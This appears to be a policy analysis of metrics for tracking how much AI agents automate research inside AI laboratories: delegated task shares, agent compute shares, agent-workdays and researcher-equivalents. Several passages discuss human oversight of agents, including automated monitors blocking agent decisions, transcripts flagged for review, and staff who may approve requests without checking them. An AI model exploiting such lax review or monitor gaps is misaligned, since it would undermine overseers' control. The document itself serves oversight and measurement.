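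A laboratory should not measure delegation by the hours people actually spend, even though these are easier to record. Suppose the work in the table would take 1,000 hours without AI. Agents do 250 hours of it, which people spend 25 hours supervising. AI halves the time people need for experiment code, from 450 hours to 225, but doesn't speed up the remaining 300 hours of work. People now work 550 hours in total and spend only 25 of them, or about 5%, on delegated tasks. That percentage would fall further if the agents needed less supervision, so the laboratory would appear less automated.

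The weights could also include the agents' success rate. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index, a report on how people use Claude, weighted tasks by their importance and Claude's success rate to estimate how much of each occupation Claude could perform. If agents in the invented laboratory succeeded at 90% of monitoring and 60% of tool repairs, the importance-weighted share would fall from 15% to 12%.

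AI also changes what work a laboratory does, and a commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless for this reason. Suppose agents at the invented laboratory start building dashboards that nobody would have made by hand and that would have taken people another 1,000 hours. The delegated share of hours rises from 25% to about 63% (1,250 of 2,000), but people do as much of the original work as before.

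A government could deal with this by fixing the list of tasks and their weights for a year, much as statisticians price the same basket of goods to measure inflation. The dashboards would then not affect the figure. The list would go out of date, so the laboratory would need to revise it each year and report that year's figure under both the old and new lists. It should also report the level of each kind of work separately. In the example, a move from AL2 to AL4 in choosing experiments would matter far more than the same move in monitoring runs, and a government could miss this if it saw only the total.

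### Interventions, time and permissions

Some signs of delegation, such as how often people interrupt an agent while it is working, don't require anyone to rate tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with Claude Code. According to a summary of the study, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who approves every action in advance has to interrupt when something goes wrong, whereas a new user can refuse the next request. Delegation would therefore seem to increase with experience if a laboratory counted automatic approvals, but decrease if it counted interruptions.

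The same study found that in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it did not come only from better models. Users may also have been learning to trust the agent with longer tasks, or giving it more ambitious ones. An alert based on session length could therefore go off between model releases, when a capability test would show nothing new.

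A laboratory should count human and automated interventions separately. According to Raj, Anthropic's automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, which is more than 21,000 blocks. A separate monitoring system escalated only about 50 cases a week to people. Including the automated blocks in the company's count of interventions could make it look as though people were directing the agents closely when software was doing most of the checking.

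How researchers spend their time is another sign of delegation, and one of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose. A laboratory could ask a sample of staff at random moments what they are doing. If they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it, they would probably be delegating more. If they also spent less time choosing experiments, agents might be taking over the direction of research, which a code metric would miss.

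Review time is an ambiguous measure, though. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools that show what agents are doing and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents. If review time fell, these tools might have made supervision more efficient, or people might have stopped checking. Defect rates would help show which, because careless supervision should let more mistakes through.

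Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking permission lists, which specify what agents may do without human approval. A laboratory might let agents read logs and start small experiments but require a person to approve changes to shared code or large training runs. These rules are easy to report because the laboratory has to write them down anyway, and they reveal little about its research methods. A clear change in the rules could also trigger an alert, such as the first time a laboratory allows agents to start a training run above a certain size without approval.

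Permissions don't show how much agents use them. A laboratory may allow something months before anyone tries it, or keep an approval step that staff click through without reading. The laboratory would need to report how often agents use each permission and, where approval is still required, how often staff refuse. If staff approved 10,000 requests in a month and refused none, the agents might be very reliable, but a government should ask whether staff were reviewing the requests.

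## The share of research compute that agents consume

Another way to measure automation is by the share of a laboratory's research compute that agents use. This takes less judgment than deciding who wrote a line of code or led a task, because data centers record how many chips each job occupies and for how long. But the same laboratory could report a share of 5% or 45%, depending on whether it counts the experiments that agents launch as part of their use.

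### How a laboratory divides its compute

Chan and colleagues distinguish seven uses of compute. In pre-training, a new model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Mid-training and post-training then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning. Evaluation tests the model, and experimentation covers runs that try out researchers' ideas. The last two uses are inference, which means running an existing model. Internal inference runs the laboratory's own coding and research agents, while external deployment serves customers. Everything except external deployment is research compute.

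Outside estimates are much coarser. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, or roughly 70% of the total, and about $2 billion on inference. The estimate relies on documents that investors saw that September, which included projections for the final quarter. By 2025, OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or about 60% and 40%.

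Companies use most of their R&D compute for experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research, rather than for the final training runs of models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share for final training runs at 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Agents could therefore direct most of a laboratory's research compute without working on the final training run of a released model.

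None of these estimates separates internal inference from other R&D, so outsiders can't use them to work out the agents' share. When a laboratory belongs to a larger company, even its total is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is equivalent to 1.0 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The range is wide because Google's chips also serve cloud customers and other products. If DeepMind's agents used the equivalent of 50,000 chips, that would be 5% of the low estimate and 2% of the high one. A reporting rule would have to specify which of the parent company's chips belong to the laboratory.

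### Tagging the jobs

To run work on a large cluster, a researcher submits a job, and scheduling software assigns chips to it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its jobs in one database, recording the time each took, the type of chip, the user, the model and the kind of work. Their invented example includes a research job that took 96,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), as well as entries for customer service, internal inference and monitoring. Dean and Larsen want to use the log to check whether companies have moved compute away from making models more capable, but a laboratory could also use it to calculate the share of research compute that its agents consume.

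The log would need at least one more field, showing whether a person or an agent started each job. The research jobs in the example carry what look like employees' usernames. If an agent worked through an employee's account, its jobs would appear under the same name, and nobody could tell them apart from the employee's own. A laboratory could give its agents their own accounts, but the agent label would also have to carry over when an agent starts other agents, or when it writes a program that launches jobs every night for months.

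Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to tag jobs sent to the cluster and another to tag agent and chat records. The second could help show whether the agent thought of the experiment or merely started it for someone, which can't be determined from an account name.

Internal inference is harder to separate because the same server may answer a customer and a researcher's agent at the same time. The laboratory then has to divide the server's time between them, for instance by the number of tokens each used. Token counts give only an approximate split, because a model usually uses less compute to read a token than to write one, and agents read a lot.

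### Running agents and running their experiments

A hypothetical laboratory uses 100 units of research compute in a year. Its agents use 5 units for their own inference and another 40 for the experiments they launch.

| Use of research compute | Units |
|---|---|
| Running the agents | 5 |
| Experiments that people design and agents launch | 25 |
| Experiments that agents design and launch | 15 |
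| Experiments that agents design and people launch | 10 |
| All other research, including final training runs | 45 |

If only the first row counts, the agents' share is 5%. If the experiments they launch count too, it is 5 + 25 + 15 = 45%. A laboratory could instead add the experiments that agents design, whoever launches them, which would give 5 + 15 + 10 = 30%. A trigger at 25% would alert the government under the second and third definitions but not the first.

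The 5% figure measures how much machine labor the laboratory uses. It is the easiest to define, but it leaves out most of what makes automated research consequential. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked for a total of more than 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute in the Anthropic safety project where agents far outperformed two human researchers. That is about $22 per agent-hour, which is very little for a laboratory that spends billions. Agents could do a lot of research like this before their share of compute became noticeable.

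Research teams compete for chips, so a laboratory that lets agents decide how to spend 30% of them is trusting the agents with a scarce resource. The share of compute used by experiments that agents design is therefore a better measure of delegation than the share used by runs that agents launch, because an agent can start an enormous run by typing one command that a researcher dictated. But someone has to judge who designed each experiment, which brings back the subjective ratings that a compute metric was supposed to avoid. A laboratory should report each row of the table separately, so that the government can see which one is growing.

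A single large run can also distort the launch share. If the final training run takes 10% of a year's research compute but lasts only three months, it uses about 40% of the compute in that quarter. If agents launch 45% of the rest, their share for the quarter is 27% when a person launches the final run and 67% when an agent does. Reporting final training runs separately would prevent this distortion.

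In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same practice task many times, often with the tools that a working agent would have. This takes a lot of inference, but the model isn't doing research for the laboratory. Laboratories also run models to generate synthetic training data. Epoch AI points out that synthetic data and newer forms of post-training can consume significant compute that regulations based on training compute often leave out. The sensible rule for calculating the agents' share is to classify inference by its purpose. Inference counts as running agents when an agent is helping a researcher, while practice attempts count as part of the training job. The training job counts toward the agents' share only if an agent designed or launched it.

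### Choosing a unit

A laboratory can measure compute in at least four ways.

| Unit | What it measures | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Arithmetic operations that the chips perform | Gives little weight to work that leaves chips partly idle |
| Chip-hours | Time that a job occupies the chips | An hour on a new chip buys more computing than an hour on an old one |
| Cost | What the laboratory pays for the compute | Changes with rental prices and contracts |
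| API list price | What developers outside the company would pay for the same use | Includes a profit margin, and the company sets the price |

Agents' share of compute can differ greatly between FLOP and chip-hours because jobs differ in utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that they achieve. Inference has lower utilization than training. If agents occupy 5 of 100 chip-hours at 10% utilization, and all other jobs run at 30%, the agents perform only 0.5 / (0.5 + 28.5), or about 1.7%, of the FLOP. Chip-hours better reflect what the laboratory gives up to run the agents, because no other job can use a chip while they occupy it.

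To convert FLOP into spending, Denain and Wu use the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The part in parentheses is the number of operations that one chip performs in an hour. The Nvidia H800 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a job of 10²⁵ FLOP on H800s would cost about $22 million. At 10% utilization, it would cost $56 million.

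Chip-hours are probably the best basis for a trigger, if the laboratory adjusts for chip type. Epoch AI does this by converting every chip into H100 equivalents. Costs are easier to audit, but a laboratory that negotiated cheaper rental for its inference servers would report a lower agent share even if its research had not changed.

All four units share a weakness because the agents' own inference keeps getting more efficient. If the invented laboratory made inference twice as efficient, its agents could do the same work with 2.5 units of compute instead of 5. If it then used the other 2.5 units for experiments, the share of compute that runs agents would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The 45% launch share would change less, staying the same if agents launched the extra experiments and falling to 42.5% if people did.

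Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. At a laboratory that followed both trends, the share of research compute used by agents doing the same amount of work as a year earlier would fall from 5% to about 1.1%. If the share instead stayed at 5%, the agents would be doing 4.6 times as much work, and a government that tracked only the share would miss the increase.

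### GovAI's two compute metrics

Chan and colleagues propose that laboratories report how much compute goes to each of the seven uses, and they would look for a shift toward internal inference. They consider this fairly feasible because companies already track compute closely to manage costs and plan large runs.

Comparing internal inference with external deployment helps correct for company growth, but the ratio also depends on how much customers use the laboratory's products. A laboratory might use 5 units of compute for internal inference and 50 for customers, a ratio of 10%. If a popular product doubled customer use, the ratio would fall to 5% even though the agents were as busy as before. A shortage of customers would raise the ratio. Chan and colleagues also warn that investors' demands can change the balance, that efficiency gains can reduce the compute an activity needs, and that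 laboratories with different workflows may categorize the same job differently.

Their second metric is the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100,

where total R&D spending includes labor, compute and other costs. If AI takes over work that people used to do, spending should shift from salaries to compute and the share should rise. But it can rise for other reasons, and automation won't necessarily raise it. This table shows what could happen at an invented laboratory, with amounts in billions of dollars.

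| Situation | Compute | Staff | Other | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| Agents replace half the staff | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 71% |
| Chip rental prices rise by half | 9 | 3 | 1 | 69% |
| Agents make researchers more valuable, so the laboratory hires a third more | 6 | 4 | 1 | 55% |

The second and third rows look almost the same, although only one involves automation. Wasteful use of chips could produce the same rise as automation. The last row is at least as big a problem for a trigger. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes people more productive at the tasks that still need them. The capital share could then fall while agents took over more of the work.

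A high capital share of R&D spending is weak evidence that AI is leading the research. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $2.9 billion for staff and everything else other than compute for R&D and inference. Even if all $2.9 billion went to R&D, the $4.1 billion spent on R&D compute would have been about 59% of the $7.0 billion R&D total. Yet in February 2026, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development.

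The capital share is more useful alongside the compute breakdown, which can show whether the extra money went to training or internal inference. A laboratory could also exclude large training runs by comparing the cost of its agents' inference directly with its researchers' pay.

### What the laboratories have published

No frontier laboratory appears to have published the share of its research compute that agents consume, under either definition. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures that come close.

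OpenAI's daily figures per researcher, over $600 at the median and $7,000 at the 90th percentile, cover only inference, valued at API prices. They apply to everyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures don't show what OpenAI pays to run the agents, as The Rundown AI notes, although Fortune (2026) described the $600 as computing costs. Epoch AI inferred from OpenAI's reported 2024 revenue and spending that a 50% profit margin on inference was plausible. At that margin, $600 of inference at list price would cost OpenAI about $300.

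The median also understates average use, because a few people use far more than the rest. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths use at least $600, the average must be at least 0.1 × 7,000 + 0.4 × 600 = $940 a day, even if the rest use nothing.

This allows a very rough estimate of the narrow share. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half goes to R&D, as in 2025, and the research organization has 2,000 people (a number chosen only for illustration), then at $940 per person per day their agents would use about $690 million of inference a year at list prices. That is about 2.7% of the R&D compute budget, or 1.4% if inference costs half its list price. The true share could be several times higher, because the heaviest users may spend far more than $7,000. But the estimate suggests that the share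 would be far below a 25% trigger if only the agents' own inference counted.

OpenAI can already sort at least some of its jobs by purpose. It reported that most of the reinforcement learning runs on its Astra models between July 20 and August 6, measured by chips allocated, were meant to test safety and security improvements. It could also see compute move to other models when it restricted Astra.

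One of the three measurements Anthropic published in September 2026 covers compute allocation, with a focus on safety. In a sample week in July, about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work, according to Raj. For AI-driven R&D, the safety share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluation as safety work. Compute that advanced safety and capability equally counted as capability work, so Anthropic considers both figures conservative, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

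The 12% is the share of AI-driven compute that went to safety, not the agents' share of research compute. To calculate it, Anthropic must have identified, or at least estimated, which compute was AI-driven. This suggests that Anthropic can already tag such jobs and could publish the agents' share.

The two percentages also limit that share, if they cover the same week and the same pool of compute. If AI-driven work had taken 60% of R&D compute, its safety projects alone would have used 7.2% of the total (0.60 × 12%), which is more than the 6% that Anthropic reported for all safety work. AI-driven work therefore took at most about half of the compute, or slightly more allowing for rounding.

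The share depends on how much of the remaining compute went to safety. If it was 4%, AI-driven work took 25% of R&D compute, and if it was 2%, 40%. The share also depends on what Anthropic counted as AI-driven. Infobae describes compute that agents guided, while The Indian Express describes research that AI carried out, and either description could include experiments that agents launched. If those experiments count, Anthropic might already have reached a 25% trigger in July.

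## Counting agents and converting them into researchers

A laboratory can also report how many agents it runs. This is the easiest usage metric to picture, because most people have some idea what it would mean for a company to hire another thousand workers. But the count depends on what the laboratory treats as one agent, and can fall when agents get better. Converting it into researchers also requires some guesswork.

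### What to count

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why two versions of a model perform differently. The agent reads the records for half an hour and then starts four subagents, which are agents that another agent launches to do part of its task. Each subagent spends an hour on one possible cause while the main agent waits. The main agent then starts an experiment, waits two hours for it to finish, and spends half an hour writing up the result. The main agent calls the model 40 times and each subagent calls it 50 times. The laboratory could report any of these figures:

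| What the laboratory counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions that a person started | 1 |
| Agents, including subagents | 5 |
| Model calls (single requests for the model's next output) | 240 |
| Running time, including waiting | 8 hours |
| Running time, excluding waiting | 5 hours |

Counting sessions leaves out most of the work once agents launch other agents. The number of model calls depends too much on how engineers design the software, since one model may write a whole program in a single call while another needs thirty. Running time, excluding waiting, is the most stable measure, because the total would still have been five hours if the main agent had examined the four causes itself, one after another.

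Some agents do very little while they are running. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a small company gave seven agents a computer and $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible over 72 hours. Almost all of them put themselves to sleep for most of that time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, so that agent was switched on for nine agent-workdays but awake for fewer than four.

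Some waiting time should arguably count, because a researcher who waits for a test to finish is still at work. But an idle agent costs almost nothing, so a laboratory could leave thousands of them open for weeks. A reasonable rule would count short waits but stop the clock once an agent has gone five minutes without calling the model.

### Little's law

The number of concurrent agents, meaning agents running at the same moment, depends on how many start and how long they last. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the relationship:

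average concurrent agents = starts per hour × mean duration in hours.

If a laboratory starts 2,000 agents an hour and each runs for half an hour, every hour adds 1,000 agent-hours of running time, so an average of 1,000 agents are running at once. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for any mix of long and short runs, as long as the averages cover a period in which about as many agents finish as start.

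If a new model does the same tasks in 15 minutes, the laboratory still starts 2,000 agents an hour and gets the same work done, but the average count falls to 500. That would put the laboratory back below a government trigger set at 800 concurrent agents. The laboratory could then double its output by starting 4,000 agents an hour, without raising the count above its original level.

The count can also rise because agents are running more slowly. If overloaded servers make each agent take an hour instead of half an hour, the laboratory has 2,000 concurrent agents and no extra output. Total running time has the same weakness, because it is the average count multiplied by the length of the period. A laboratory should therefore report how many tasks its agents complete as well as how long they run.

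### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. If that number held around the clock, the agents ran for a combined 720,000 hours a day, or 90,000 eight-hour workdays.

Little's law gives a rough estimate of how long each agent ran. Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and Business Today puts the rate at one to two per 1,000. These figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or roughly 300,000 to 600,000 an hour. If each transcript records one agent, and all the figures cover the same agents, the average agent ran for only three to six minutes. Most of the 30,000 would then be brief helpers, unlike a colleague who works on a problem all day. The average could be longer if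 the monitoring system also covers other platforms or splits long runs into several transcripts.

The agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Spread over 30,000 agents running all month, that is about 45 per agent-hour, or one every 80 seconds. This suggests that most of the agents were active rather than idle, although a busy minority making a decision every few seconds could produce the same average.

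### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI reports that in mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays, or 24.8 hours of agent running time, for every human workday. OpenAI says that before June, its agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. A trigger set at one agent-workday per human workday would therefore have gone off in the summer of 2026.

By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The October figure is per calendar day, including weekends, while the August figure of 3.1 is per human workday, so comparing them directly understates the increase. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure is equivalent to 5.7 × 7/5, or about 8 per workday, which means usage rose from 3.1 to about 8 in roughly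 two months.

OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds were running at least four, and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI bases this measure on daily peaks and includes subagents. A researcher who gives one agent one task therefore counts as running four agents if that agent launches three others, even for a minute.

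Average use is much lower than these peaks suggest. At 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, a researcher's agents run for a combined total of about 46 hours every 24 hours, so just under two are running on average. A government should base a trigger on the average, because a single busy moment can determine the peak.

### Why the two companies' figures don't compare

Anthropic's 90,000 agent-workdays a day are hard to compare with OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. If Anthropic had 3,000 research and engineering staff (a number chosen only for illustration), it would be running 30 agent-workdays per person per day, about ten times OpenAI's figure. Some of that gap may be real, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

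Anthropic's figure is a total for a single platform, so comparing it with OpenAI's requires the number of people who use that platform. The scope also differs, because OpenAI's figure covers most of its researchers' use of coding agents. The companies may also count subagents and waiting time differently. If Anthropic counts every three-minute subagent and OpenAI counts only longer sessions, the same work would produce a much larger figure at Anthropic.

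"At any one time" could also mean a typical moment in the working day. Suppose 30,000 agents run for ten hours a day and 6,000 run for the other fourteen. The total is then 384,000 agent-hours, or 48,000 agent-workdays, a little over half of the round-the-clock figure.

### From running time to researchers

A government may care more about how much research the agents do than how long they run. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that 3.1 agent-workdays may sound like three additional researchers. The two would be equivalent only if an agent got as much done in an hour as a researcher does.

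A researcher-equivalent is a unit for this comparison. The number of researcher-equivalents is the number of human researchers whose output a group of agents would match. One way to estimate it is

researcher-equivalents = (agent-hours per day / 8) × success rate × relative output × parallel discount.

The success rate is the share of running time that agents spend on tasks they complete successfully. Relative output is how much an agent gets done in an hour of successful work, compared with a researcher. The parallel discount accounts for the output lost when many agents work at the same time.

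If 1,000 agents run all day, they work 24,000 hours, or 3,000 eight-hour workdays. If they spend a quarter of this time on successful tasks, and do a fifth as much as a researcher per successful hour, their average hourly output is 5% of a researcher's. Before the discount, they are equivalent to 3,000 × 0.05 = 150 researchers. If they spend 40% of their time on successful tasks and do half as much as a researcher per successful hour, their average output is 20% of a researcher's, equivalent to 600 researchers. Agents also run at weekends, so over a whole week they would be equivalent to 210 or 840 researchers who work five days.

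Although agents can sometimes finish a four-hour task in minutes, a figure of 20% or less may be reasonable because much of their running time goes into work that is worth little, such as checking other agents' results or building unneeded tools. A laboratory has to decide how to value that work before it can estimate relative output.

### How much is measured

Of the four inputs, running time is the only one that laboratories measure directly, and even there they have not settled what to count.

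OpenAI measures some of its agents' success rates. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varies a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

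These are shares of tasks, but the formula uses a share of running time. If agents succeed at 46% of tasks but spend twice as long on each failure, only about 30% of their running time is spent on successful tasks. On the other hand, a task that an agent nearly finished before a person stepped in counts as a failure here, even though the agent may have saved that person hours.

An agent's output relative to a researcher's is mostly a guess, but researchers could measure it on tasks with records of both human and agent work. The Decoder describes METR's attempt to do this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% speedup. In a hypothetical case where agents ran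 for 1,000 hours and found a 5% speedup, they would have matched about 80 hours of human work, so each agent would have produced about 8% as much per hour as a researcher.

METR stresses that the 16-hour figure is very uncertain. Most of the human time went into ideas that didn't work, so a fair comparison has to include the agents' failures too. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version that people had already heavily optimized, the models made only small contributions.

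Agents' output relative to researchers' also depends on the size of the task. In a note on this method, METR (2026) observes that agents currently do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because the returns to spending more on agents fall faster. The same agents could therefore produce more than a researcher on a problem that takes an afternoon and very little on one that takes months. A single percentage for a whole laboratory averages over short and long tasks, so it will shift as researchers give agents longer ones.

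Measuring the time that agents save people is getting harder too. METR (2026) says in its February progress report that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long each task took. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, it isn't obvious how much of that hour belongs to each task.

### The discount for parallel work

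Adding researchers to a problem usually brings diminishing returns. Two people may test the same idea without knowing it, later arrivals get less promising ideas, and everyone spends more time coordinating. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

Groups of agents can also easily lose running time to coordination. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes a test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a colony in a computer game. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for a single piece of fertilizer. A game is weak evidence about a research laboratory, but the researchers who ran the test said this resembled what they had seen when working with coding agents.

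The discount should cover only the part of these losses that exceeds what human researchers would incur. A researcher-equivalent compares agents with people, and 600 human researchers would also get in each other's way. The extra loss from using agents could be large, because copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes. But agents can also read one another's notes in seconds and may coordinate better than people do, in which case there would be no extra loss.

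A simple way to write the discount is to raise the undiscounted number, B, to a power:

researcher-equivalents after the discount = B^e.

When e is 1, agents lose no more from working in parallel than people do. A smaller e means a greater loss, which grows with the number of agents. For the same 1,000 agents:

| Value of e | Agents at 5% of a researcher's output | Agents at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra loss) | 150 | 600 |
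| 0.9 | 91 | 316 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 167 |
| 0.7 | 33 | 88 |

These values of e are guesses, and so are the 5% and the 20%. The result ranges from 33 to 600 researchers, even though the number of agents and their running time stay the same.

Diminishing returns also make it important whether agents add researchers or speed up the existing ones. If a team's output grows with the square root of its size, doubling the team raises output by about 41%, while making everyone on it twice as fast doubles output. Kwa (2026), in a note that some of his METR colleagues disagree with, estimates this kind of speed-up for Anthropic's researchers from the company's eightfold rise in merged code. By his estimate, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the extra code is as good and as concise as the old.

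### Working backward from what researchers say

Another approach is to estimate what an agent-workday contributes by asking researchers how much they value their agents. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organization what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, each person's agents contribute as much as two-thirds of a researcher. Each person uses about eight agent-workdays per workday, so each agent-workday is worth around 8% of a researcher's day, net of failures and losses from parallel work.

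This figure falls between the 5% and 20% in the example, but it comes from answers to a hypothetical question. Respondents may have imagined losing their least productive colleagues first. If the 40% of colleagues they would give up produce only a quarter of the team's output, each agent-workday is worth about 4% of a researcher's day.

Other answers imply that agents are worth more. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer together with a 2024 model, so nearly all of them value the agents at more than one engineer. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken literally, that figure means agents add the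 work of 11 people for each user, though the company's models were improving at only 1.9 times their earlier rate.

The estimates range from a third of a researcher per person to 11. Some of the difference may be real, since the companies use different models and Anthropic's figure covers only users of its best one. But people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI, and the more work they delegate, the less recent experience they have of doing it themselves.

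Estimates of how many agents a company could run are an even weaker guide. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but this figure measures what the chips can support, and a laboratory may use its chips for something else.

A government should therefore set its trigger in active agent-workdays per human workday rather than in researcher-equivalents. If the threshold were 200 researcher-equivalents, the laboratory in the example could report 33 or 600 from the same logs, depending on which assumptions it preferred. The laboratory should also report completed tasks and research headcount, so that government analysts can convert the figures themselves, using the same assumptions for every company.

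## How closely usage follows acceleration

Agent-workdays and lines of code measure how busy a laboratory's agents are, but a government wants to know whether AI progress is speeding up. Greater use of AI speeds up progress only if it produces more output, the output helps research, and the research leads to better models. Some of the gain is lost at each step. By one estimate for Anthropic, producing eight times as much code per person yields less than three times as much research per person and makes AI progress less than twice as fast.

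### From use to output

People can use AI without producing more, so a usage metric can rise even while work slows down. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, as Kwa recounts in his note on Anthropic's code output.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved a lot since then and Kwa attributes part of the effect to the developers' inexperience with AI. In later METR research, survey participants reported that AI roughly doubled their productivity. METR could not run a randomized trial to check this, because developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly. The survey is weaker evidence than a trial, since the developers in 2025 were wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

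Output inside the laboratories has clearly risen. At Anthropic, merged code per contributor was flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The increase accompanied wider use of the company's coding agent, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so researchers might have run more experiments anyway. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to increase as much as these figures.

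A laboratory may also be unable to use everything its staff and agents produce. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

### How a bottleneck limits the gain

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 hours, with 50 spent writing code, 10 reviewing it, and 40 deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If agents make the coding eight times faster, it takes 6.25 hours. The project then takes 56.25 hours, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. If the agents became twice as fast again, the team would save only about 3 more hours, and its speed would rise by 6%.

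Most of the team's time now goes into work that hasn't sped up, as Amdahl's law implies. Reviewing, deciding and interpreting used to take half of the team's time and now take 89% of it. An AI reviewer that halved the review time would save 5 hours, more than the team would gain from another doubling of coding speed. Anthropic has begun to address this bottleneck by having Claude check proposed changes. In a test on past changes, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's chat website.

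The team in this example does the same kind of project as before but finishes sooner, so it writes about 1.8 times as much code per week, even though it writes each line eight times faster. Infinitely fast agents could at most double its code output, because the other half of the work would still take as long. Anthropic's researchers therefore can't just be doing their old projects faster, unless coding used to take up nearly all their time. They must be producing more code for each hour of other work, or the code must have become longer or less valuable.

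### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

Kwa's July 2026 note, which gives his own view and not METR's, starts from the formula

U = M^β,

where U is researcher uplift, M is the factor by which code output has risen, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. It comes from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β).

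If the amount of other work stays the same and code rises by a factor of M, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. An eightfold rise in code then gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83.

This exceeds the twofold limit in the earlier example because, in the formula, code can replace some of the other work. A researcher who can build an experiment in minutes may try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

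Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the inputs have to stay in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, it becomes Cobb-Douglas, and higher values mean that code replaces other work more easily. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, but Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on it:

| σ | Rise in code written per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
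|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |

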